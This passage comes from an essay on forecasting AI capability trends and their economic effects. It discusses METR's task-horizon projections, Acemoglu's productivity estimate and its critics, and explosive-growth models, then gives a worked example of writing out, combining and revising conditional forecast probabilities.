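It is less clear whether electricity and data will limit progress. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, so they can delay even a funded project. Companies have already trained models on much of the good text on the internet, although in mathematics and programming a model can generate new problems and check its own answers. METR saw no convincing sign that computing power, data or a shortage of ideas would hold Anthropic back significantly within 12 months. It isn't confident about this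 because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It made no such claim for later years.

Companies or governments could also slow progress on purpose. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. METR measured Anthropic's doubled pace during the same weeks, so support for a slowdown is weak evidence that one will happen. A one-year halt would delay every later milestone by about a year, while permanently halving the pace would move a milestone from ten years away to twenty.

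### How far ahead the projection is useful

For the next year, the trend is a good guide to performance on checkable tasks. Starting from 40 hours, the two doubling times give 130 and 320 hours by December 2027, and METR's fastest fit gives about 700. A forecaster could reasonably put 80% probability on a range of 80 to 800 hours. The lower end allows for a doubling time of a year, and the upper end allows for a little more acceleration. This forecast is a weak guide to judgment or long unattended work, where the few available measurements cover only months.

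The argument for predicting capability five years ahead is that the trend has continued through large changes. Between 2019 and 2026 companies changed how they train models, METR changed its tasks, and the task horizon went from two seconds to many hours. The old forecast from GPT-2 and GPT-4 missed by 21 months, which is tolerable for a five-year forecast. Some thresholds are also close. METR's original paper projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. That is only about two doublings from a horizon of 40 hours. Models would fail to reach it by December 2031 only if the average doubling time rose to 29 months.

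The case against a confident five-year forecast is that five years is most of the length of the record, and the record doesn't cover the two largest uncertainties. Nobody has a long data series for messy work, and nobody has seen AI do most of the research on its successor. In the table above, three of the six combinations reach year-long projects by December 2031. To be confident either way, a forecaster has to know how well benchmark results carry over to real work, and the evidence for that is a few months of figures from one company. So it is reasonable to be nearly certain that AI will complete month-long benchmark tasks by the end of 2031, and to give roughly even odds that it will complete year-long projects in real workplaces by then.

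The ten-year forecast depends on its margin for error. Five of the six combinations reach year-long projects by December 2036, and the sixth does so in 2038. A sceptic who rejects the fast trend, allows for a 20-fold gap and expects some slowdown may still have to accept that this will happen within ten years. Disagreements about the exact pace dominate the public argument but hardly affect the ten-year forecast.

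On the other side, the projection would cover a longer period than the record it comes from, and spending can't keep growing for that whole period. The 20-fold gap could also provide no real margin. If a year-long project needs an ability that models lack altogether, such as learning from experience on the job, no number of doublings on tidy tasks will supply it. This objection is hard to answer with trend data. The best reply is that critics have often named a missing ability that later models turned out to have, but we can't infer from this that models will gain the next one too.

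The objection is strongest for events that depend on every task, such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). No task horizon corresponds to HLMI, so forecasters can't use the trend to date it. The trend is still relevant to how the probability is spread over time. If larger budgets and faster research are enough to bring about such an event, they will probably do so while both are still growing quickly, roughly until the early 2030s. If they aren't, progress will depend more on new ideas, whose timing is hard to predict. The yearly chance of the event should therefore be highest over the next five or six years and lower after that, with a long tail. The median date may fall after the peak, in a year when the event is less likely than it was earlier.

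## Forecasting economic impact five and ten years ahead

Turning a capability forecast into an economic one requires several more estimates. If AI can complete month-long software projects by 2031, the effect on output will depend on how much other work AI can do, how much of that work it does more cheaply than people after including the cost of checking the results, how many firms have adopted it by then, and what else limits production. Published estimates of AI's economic effect range from less than 1% of extra productivity over a decade to 30% growth in a single year.

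### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the best-known low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that doesn't come from more labour or capital. He uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting, which implies that if a task makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2% (2% × 10%).

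To apply this to AI, Acemoglu needs four inputs:

- AI could do or help with 19.9% of work, measured by pay. Economists call this work "exposed".
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of the exposed work within ten years.
- Where they use it, they will save 27% of the labour cost.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks, and capital makes up the rest.

The first pair gives the share of work that AI changes, 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6%. The second gives the fall in the cost of that work, 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15.4%. Together they give

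0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071.

Acemoglu's working paper estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains would have to come from work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success. The published estimates are 0.66%, or 0.53% with an allowance for harder tasks.

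GDP should rise by more than TFP, because firms also invest in equipment to use the new technology. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that GDP will rise by 1.1–1.6% over the decade.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table replaces each input with a much more optimistic one, then raises it to 100%. The other inputs stay the same.

| Input | Acemoglu | Optimistic value | TFP gain with that value | TFP gain at 100% |
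|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 19.9% | 50% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Exposed work that is profitable to change | 23% | 80% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 60% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| All three together | | | 13.7% | |

None of the three inputs explains the low result on its own. Even if AI did the affected work with no labour at all, TFP would rise by only 2.6% in ten years. But the inputs are multiplied together, so a forecaster who thinks all three are somewhat too low can reach an estimate 19 times as high.

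All three inputs also come from early systems. In 2023, researchers rated which tasks were exposed, with GPT-4 in mind. The 27% is the average from two experiments, one with an early assistant for customer-support staff and one in which people wrote documents with ChatGPT. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology. That study mostly considered firms that would have to pay for their own custom system, whereas firms can share a language model and pay by the word. I think the 23% is the weakest of the three inputs and probably too low for 2036.

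Better models should also save more time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an experiment with translators, points out that repeating the early studies with newer models would probably give much larger effects. A follow-up with consultants, analysts and managers, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), found that each year of progress in the best models cut the time for a task by 8%. Extending that trend for ten years gave a productivity effect of 175.1%, which the paper put into Acemoglu's formula:

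0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20.

The calculation that gives a 20% gain in a decade has two problems. It leaves out the share of work that is profitable to change, and it treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker whose productivity rises by 175% does 2.75 times as much per hour, which saves 64% of the labour cost. Using 64% instead of 175.1% reduces the gain to about 7%, and also including Acemoglu's 23% for the share of work that is profitable to change reduces it to 1.7%. The true figure would be somewhat higher if people bought more of whatever became cheaper, because Hulten's theorem is only an approximation for large changes. Still, most of the difference between 0.7% and 20% comes from how the paper used the formula, and fairly little from the improvement in AI.

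A more basic objection is that the formula counts only savings on existing work. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on research, where the largest gains could lie. Evidence from firms supports the broader objection. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a study in which companies that invested in AI grew faster mainly because they developed new products, growth that no cost-saving formula would have predicted. The gains were concentrated in larger firms.

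### Other estimates on the same scale

Economists who use similar methods with other inputs get higher figures, but these are hard to compare because some are totals and others are yearly rates, and some measure TFP while others measure output per worker. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises several, including estimates by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2023, the bank Goldman Sachs published estimates of a 7% rise in world GDP and an extra 1.5 percentage points of labour-productivity growth a year. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists the second figure.

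The table converts everything to output per worker. It multiplies TFP growth by 1.5, because in standard models firms respond to higher TFP by giving each worker more capital.

| Source | Original estimate | Extra growth per year (percentage points) | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP 1.1–1.6% higher after ten years | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.6% |
| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
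| OECD, 2024 | TFP growth up 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.4–0.9 | 4–9% |
| OECD, 2025, highly exposed countries | Labour productivity growth up 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |
| Goldman Sachs, world | GDP 7% higher after ten years | 0.7 | 7% |
| Goldman Sachs, labour productivity | Growth up 1.5 points a year | 1.5 | 16% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth up 0.5–1.3 points a year | 0.8–2.0 | 8–21% |

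American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so the top of Aghion and Bunel's range would double the usual rate. That would be a historic boom, but far smaller than the 20% jump in world output used earlier as a test of transformative impact.

Some of these ten-year periods start later than today. Goldman Sachs counted its extra 1.5 points from the time when adoption is already widespread, so the figure is not a forecast for 2036. Adoption also usually starts slowly, so less than half of the gain arrives in the first five years. Suppose firms use AI for 5% of work today, 15% in five years and 40% in ten. If the saving on each task stays the same, the first five years bring 10 of the 35 points of new adoption, or 29% of the gain. A forecast of 7% by 2036 then implies about 2% by 2031.

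### The argument for explosive growth

Some economists think all these estimates miss the main effect of AI, because the estimates describe a tool that makes workers cheaper. An AI system that could replace workers altogether would be a kind of labour that companies could manufacture.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous record. Their main argument starts from a simple model in which output Y depends on technology A and on capital K, which includes the AI workers:

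Y = A × Kᵝ.

Today an economy can reinvest its output in machines, but it can't use it to double the number of people. If AI can do people's work, it can reinvest in everything. Suppose β is 1, so that twice as many factories and AI workers produce twice as much. Some of the AI workers do research, and better technology raises output further. Ideas get harder to find, but on a well-known estimate for the American economy, doubling research inputs still eventually raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling all the inputs therefore multiplies output by

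2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

The economy then has more than twice as much to reinvest, so the next doubling comes sooner. Growth speeds up as long as β + 0.32 is greater than 1. This means β must be above 0.68, so the feedback could continue despite quite serious shortages of other inputs. Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell reviewed the theoretical models and similarly concluded that if AI automates both production and research, growth can accelerate until some other limit stops it.

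Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether making more AI workers would be enough without better technology. They estimate that computing power equal to one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output, as many countries do, could grow by more than 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, the economy would have to invest all of its output. Chip prices halve roughly every two and a half years, so a tenfold drop would take about eight years.

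#### When people still do some of the work

A third argument allows for jobs that AI can't do. Let f be the share of tasks that still need people. Output depends on every task, so the human ones become bottlenecks, but people who used to do other work can move into them. If AI makes the automated tasks almost free, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that describes how badly a shortage of one task holds up the rest. Evidence on how easily firms replace labour with capital suggests a ρ between −1.2 and −0.14. The table uses −1, towards the pessimistic end, and −2, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider implausibly pessimistic.

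| Tasks that AI takes over | Output multiplied by (ρ = −1) | Output multiplied by (ρ = −2) | Yearly growth if it takes ten years (ρ = −1) | If it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4 | 2.8 | 15% | 7% |
| 75% | 16 | 8 | 32% | 15% |
| 90% | 100 | 32 | 58% | 26% |

The first row uses Acemoglu's figure for the share of work that AI affects. Even if AI did all of that work for free, output would rise by only about 10%. Most of the difference between the low and the explosive forecasts therefore comes from what share of tasks AI takes over and how quickly.

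The table exaggerates the gains from partial automation, because AI labour is never free. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. Real growth on this scale would also require an enormous number of new chips, robots and power stations.

### What could hold growth back

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one of them does is higher. With five independent obstacles, each with a 15% chance of blocking it, that chance would be 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the obstacles aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. Overall, they give about even odds that AI will both automate work widely and cause explosive growth by 2100. Karger and colleagues report this estimate as a 50%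 chance of explosive growth if AI can broadly replace labour, which is a weaker claim because it assumes the automation.

Delays matter more when a forecast's deadline is near. An obstacle that delays explosive growth by 15 years hardly affects a forecast that such growth will occur by 2100, but it makes the same forecast for 2036 wrong.

**Tasks that stay slow.** Physical work, care and any task for which a human must be responsible may resist automation for a long time. Research has slow steps too, such as clinical trials, which must wait for the disease to progress however quickly AI designs the drug. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews recent growth models, describes work by the economist Benjamin Jones in which hard research steps limit what AI can add. It also cites a 2026 model in which growth still becomes explosive if automation spreads fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu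 argue that automating the last tasks adds the most value, because each one removes a remaining bottleneck. If they are right, growth could look ordinary for years and then rise very quickly, so slow growth in 2031 would be weak evidence about growth in 2045.

Growth of 30% a year means doubling the stock of factories, machines and power stations about every two and a half years. China sustained growth of around 10% a year, and about 15% in its best years, while copying technology from other countries. Erdil and Besiroglu think that twice China's best rate is believable with AI's help. It may be, but the robots and power plants have to be built first. I find this need for physical capital the most persuasive reason to doubt explosive growth by 2036.

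**Regulation.** Governments can limit the training of models, or require human involvement in hospitals and courtrooms. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because any country that relaxed them would gain so much. They cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded for decades before the government gave up in the 1840s. The example supports their view that regulation eventually fails, but it also shows that a ban can remain in force for 60 years.

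Firms may adopt AI slowly, or not at all, even where the technology works. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists the costs of checking AI output, assuring its quality, accepting legal liability and connecting AI to existing systems. Better models should reduce the checking cost most, because firms can inspect fewer results as errors become rarer.

The productivity J-curve described earlier makes the first years look worse than they are. GDP can make them look better, because spending on data centres counts as output when companies build them, whether or not anyone finds a good use for them. An early rise in GDP may therefore come from construction, so a forecaster should also look for a rise in productivity outside the AI industry.

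### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did.

Their argument would hold even if models kept improving as fast as they have. Before a new model affects output, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their procedures, staffing and contracts. There is a limit to how fast each step can happen. In work where mistakes are costly, firms and regulators extend a system's role only after they have watched it perform in a smaller one, which takes time. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, spent many years getting from impressive demonstrations to services in a few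 cities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence would remove the delay. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and an AI system has to learn it from real operations, where feedback may take months. Meanwhile, people will adapt by using AI as a tool, and more of their work will consist of deciding what it should do and checking that it did it. High benchmark scores don't refute this argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that scores will rise.

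I think the best reply is that a new company could build itself around AI from the first day and take customers from the old organisations, as online shops did from some retailers, so nobody would have to reform them. Agents that learned on the job would also shorten the delay directly. But new companies still need licences, buildings and customers' trust, and online retail took more than two decades to reach a sixth of American retail sales. Narayanan and Kapoor's view seems to me clearly the better guide for 2031, but it is less secure for 2036 because it depends on AI remaining a tool that people have to fit into their work.

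### What economists and AI experts expect

The survey of economists mentioned earlier, which Karger and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026, is the most detailed on these questions. The final sample had 69 economists, 38 superforecasters, 27 AI experts from industry, 25 from policy organisations and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete on average. Only 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited as especially well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference.

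Respondents first considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes good literature reviews and does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drives taxis anywhere a person can.
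- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The economists gave these an average probability of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. All the groups then forecast the American economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. These are their median forecasts for yearly GDP growth:

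| Group | 2025–29 overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49 overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even AI experts who assumed machines would be better than people at most tasks expected nothing close to explosive growth. The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth in this scenario would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies, roughly as much as it grew between 2016 and 2025. They were much less sure about this scenario, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

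Their other forecasts describe a larger change in who works and who earns:

| Measure for the United States | Recent level | 2030 overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly labour-productivity growth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
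| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
| Electricity used by AI | 1% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 15.0% |

Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in labour force participation under rapid AI progress, or around 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population.

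The economists' written reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many cited the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars, or the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Among the fifth of respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030, most expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. A few thought that American GDP might stop being a useful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

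#### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that economic forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. It adds that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4. The economist Tom Cunningham has also argued that the disagreement is about AI rather than economics.

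Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They attributed about 84% of the spread in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% to disagreement about growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario would happen.

That result is less decisive than it looks, because disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress can substantially affect growth forecasts only if forecasters think such progress has a large effect on growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. On their median forecasts, rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If the sample had included many people who expected rapid AI progress to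 produce 20% growth, the same disagreement about its likelihood would have had a large effect on the overall forecast. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed people with the most extreme views, and that the historical charts on the survey screen may have pulled answers towards past values.

In the survey, AI experts and economists disagreed about economic growth even when they assumed the same AI scenario. The AI experts expected growth of 5.3% by the late 2040s, and the economists expected 3.5%.

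### Would faster progress change the economists' forecasts?

AI may already be ahead of what some respondents imagined, at least in mathematics and programming. One can estimate how much that should move the economists' forecasts from their own answers. Their medians for growth in 2025–29 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by their probabilities, these give

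0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%,

which matches their overall forecast. If they raised the rapid scenario to 50% and reduced the others in proportion, the result would be 2.8%. If they became certain of it, the result would be 3.3%. Capability news alone can therefore add at most 0.8 points, unless it also changes their minds about economics.

There is some evidence that giving the rapid scenario a higher probability doesn't change economic forecasts much. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel gave that scenario a higher probability than this sample had, but made much the same economic forecasts.

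I think the economists are probably right about 2030 and too confident about 2050. Four years is very little time for firms to reorganise, whatever AI can do. But the bottleneck formula, with ρ at −1, gives a 25% gain by 2050 if AI takes over only about 11% of tasks, and in the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. For the gain to be that small, nearly all of that ability would have to go unused, or do little good, for 20 years. Electricity was about that slow, so this is possible, but it shouldn't be the median forecast. If the rapid scenario happens, the AI experts' 5.3% seems to me a better one.

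### The evidence so far

AI use is growing faster than the economists expected. They forecast that generative AI would assist with 10.1% of work hours in 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. Todd reports that, on a similar measure, it was already assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Even if growth slowed sharply, AI would pass 10.1% well before 2030.

This also bears on Acemoglu's calculation, in which firms use AI profitably for 4.6% of work after ten years. If every assisted task brought his saving, TFP would already be higher by

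0.057 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.9%,

more than his estimate for the decade. The real gain is probably smaller, because people also use AI where it saves little or no time, as the programmers in METR's trial did. National statistics can't settle the matter. A gain of 0.9% over three years is 0.3 points a year, too small to separate from the ordinary ups and downs of TFP growth.

Sales of AI provide another check on Acemoglu's forecast of 0.71%, which is worth about $210 billion a year in the American economy. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualised revenue of over $100 billion, about half that amount. Firms don't usually keep paying for something unless they expect to gain more than it costs. The comparison is inexact, because some customers are abroad, some are consumers, and some firms are only experimenting. But if sales double again and customers stay, 0.71% will be very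 hard to defend.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update they put the gap at 19%, but reported no widespread displacement. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar fall among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may be responsible. They also cite research showing that wages in exposed American industries haven't fallen and that the overall mix of occupations has been fairly stable. The gap for young workers is large enough to take seriously, but we still can't tell whether firms are hiring fewer beginners because of AI or because of a weak market for the same jobs.

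### What would separate the views by 2031 and 2036

The next table gives my rough reading of what each view implies for the United States.

| View | Labour-productivity growth, average for 2027–31 | Output per worker in 2036, compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains (Acemoglu) | About 2% | 1–2% higher |
| Large but ordinary gains (Goldman Sachs, Aghion and Bunel) | 2.5–3.5% | 7–21% higher |
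| Explosive growth beginning in the early 2030s | Above 3% and rising quickly | At least 50% higher |

The most useful measure by 2031 will be productivity growth. An average above 3% for five years would be strong evidence against the small estimates of AI's impact, provided that the growth also appeared outside the AI industry. An average of 2.3% would not be strong evidence either way, because growth has often moved further from its usual rate without any new technology. Unemployment may give a clearer answer. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise it to 10–20% within five years, while the economists' median forecast for 2030 was 6% even if AI progressed rapidly. Electricity use is also informative. If AI uses only 4% of American electricity in 2030, as the economists expect, there will probably be too few AI workers running for explosive growth to start soon afterwards.

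By 2036 it should be easy to tell explosive growth from smaller effects. The smaller estimates will be harder to tell apart, because they are measured against how fast the economy would have grown without AI, which nobody can observe. If that growth rate is half a point a year higher or lower than assumed, the ten-year total shifts by 5%, which is most of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Goldman Sachs's. Economists could reduce this problem by comparing industries that use a lot of AI with similar ones that don't.

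A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends on how capable AI becomes, because everyone would expect slow growth if AI stalled. Suppose an independent body finds by 2031 that AI can do most remote jobs more cheaply than people. If productivity growth is still about 2% in 2036, the argument for explosive growth will have failed under the conditions in which it should have held, at least over ten years. If growth has passed 7%, the top of the economists' range for rapid AI progress, AI will no longer look like a normal technology.

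My central forecast is that AI will raise American output per worker by 1–3% by the end of 2031 and by 4–12% by the end of 2036. I put the chance that world output will have grown by 20% in a single year at under 1% by 2031 and about 3% by 2036. On the bottleneck formula, average growth of 20% a year for a decade would require AI to take over around 60% of tasks worldwide, with enough machines to do them. A single year of 20% growth could require less automation if growth arrives late and suddenly, which is why my figure for 2036 isn't lower.

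## Writing out, revising and scoring a forecast

A forecast of economic impact depends on earlier events, so the forecaster needs probabilities for those events too. The example below, as of 1 December 2026, links three events: AI can finish year-long software projects by the end of 2031, American workers use AI widely by the end of 2034, and productivity growth has roughly doubled over the five years to 2036. All the numbers are illustrative. The 50% for the software projects matches the even odds reached earlier, and the rest are guesses to show the arithmetic.

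The productivity event is that American output per hour grows by an average of at least 4% a year between 2031 and 2036, about twice the usual rate. A 20% jump in world output by 2036 is too unlikely to be a useful example.

### Combining the probabilities

Suppose the capability event has a 50% chance. If it happens on time, wide adoption has a 60% chance, and if both happen, the productivity event has a 40% chance. The chance of all three is

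0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12.

The chance of the productivity event is higher than 12%, because it could happen without one of the others. AI might reach the capability a few months after the deadline, or less capable systems might still help many workers. A few large firms could raise their output a great deal while most people hardly used AI. Productivity could also surge for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The forecaster therefore needs a probability for every combination:

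| Capability by 2031 | Adoption by 2034 | Chance of this combination | Chance of the productivity event if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30% | 40% | 12.0% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| No | Yes | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| No | No | 35% | 2% | 0.7% |
| **Total** | | 100% | | **15.2%** |

About a fifth of the total comes from routes that miss a step.

A common mistake is to multiply the overall probabilities of the three events. Adoption has a 45% chance overall (30% + 15%), so this gives

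0.5 × 0.45 × 0.152 ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4% for all three, when the correct figure is 12%. The calculation treats the events as independent, as if firms were no more likely to adopt AI that can finish a year-long project than AI that can't.

The same mistake makes a long chain of steps look less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks progress is equally likely to be easy, in which case each of three steps has a 90% chance, or hard, in which case each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances together gives 22%. The correct answer is 38%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³. If the first two steps succeed, progress is probably easy, so the chance of the third rises to 84%. A sceptic who lists eight obstacles and multiplies today's estimates of the chance of overcoming each one will usually get a figure that is too low.

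Dates need similar care. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of reaching that capability, and a 50% chance within ten. Adding the two medians gives 2044. But if the stated points are joined with straight lines and the two waits are unrelated, the chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs is about 20% by 2036 and only 32% to about 40% by 2044. The sum of the medians is too early because either wait could be very long, and a short wait for the other can't make up for that.

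The waits may well be related. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that AI will become very good at organising its own adoption, in which case rapid self-improvement could shorten both waits. But an early arrival would also give firms and regulators less time to prepare, which could lengthen the second wait.

### The forecast in full

With its conditions and resolution rules, the worked example reads:

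> As of 1 December 2026, I give a 15% chance that American output per hour will grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2031 to 2036, a total rise of at least 21.7%. I will judge this by comparing the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first annual figure for 2036 with the 2031 figure in the same release. I give a 50% chance that a system on public sale will be able to finish year-long software projects by 31 December 2031. This software milestone is met when METR, Epoch AI or a government AI institute reports that a system has finished at least half of a set of 20 or more such projects, each for less than a skilled person's yearly pay. The organisations that wanted the software judge whether it is finished. I give this milestone an 8% chance by the end of 2027, a 75% chance by the end of 2036, and a 10% chance of never being met. I give a 45% chance that generative AI will assist with at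 least 30% of American work hours by 31 December 2034. That chance is 60% if the software milestone is met on time and 30% if it isn't. I will judge AI use by the survey series that put the share at 3.35% in 2024, or by the closest official survey if that series has ended. If the software and AI-use forecasts both come true on time, I give the productivity growth a 40% chance. These figures allow for wars, recessions and government limits on AI. The 50% for the software milestone combines 55% without a deliberate slowdown of at least a year and 30% with one, and I give such a slowdown a 20% chance.

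The capability rule is the weakest part, because a test with 20 year-long projects would be expensive and perhaps nobody will run one. A forecaster who worries about that could accept a smaller test or lower the probability.

### When to change the numbers

A forecaster who expects next month's news to raise a probability should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 50% who sees a 60% chance of good news, and would then move to 70%, must be prepared to fall to 20% on bad news:

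0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

A small rise can be the most likely outcome, as long as the less likely fall would be larger.

The passage of time works in the same way. The forecast above gives the capability event an 8% chance by the end of 2027. If that year ends without it, the chance of its happening by the end of 2031 becomes

(0.50 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.457.

The forecaster could have announced this fall to 46% in advance. There was an 8% chance that the event would happen in time and the probability would rise to 100%, and the two possible revised probabilities, weighted by their chances, must average to the original 50% (0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.457 = 0.50). If nothing else changes, the chance of the productivity event falls from 15.2% to 14.3%.

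A forecast can move to later dates in small steps simply because time passes without the event happening, but this can't explain a long series of moves to earlier dates. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, five in a row would go the same way only one time in 16. A run like that suggests the forecaster has been reacting too little to the news.

A forecaster can also react too much. If a sound forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all the later changes, including the last one to 0% or 100%, add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Going from 50% to 20% and then up to 55% already gives 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21. A forecaster who makes several such swings is probably responding to noise, though a single swing doesn't prove over-reaction.

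News can also move the near and far parts of a forecast differently. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 hadn't been unusually fast. The same evidence made METR's trend look more reliable, which was a reason to raise the chance of full automation by 2033, although according to the post, other evidence outweighed it. A forecaster who published only a median couldn't have shown these separate effects.

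### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of its revisions. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved earlier five times, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. In 2021 he had deliberately leaned towards later dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were inclined to expect AGI soon. The correction was sensible, but it now looks too large.

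Forecasts based on computing power also moved earlier. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model pointed to the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved her forecast to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding a term for AI that improves itself, so the change reflected a new model more than new data.

From 2025 the AI Futures Project moved in both directions:

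| Date | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
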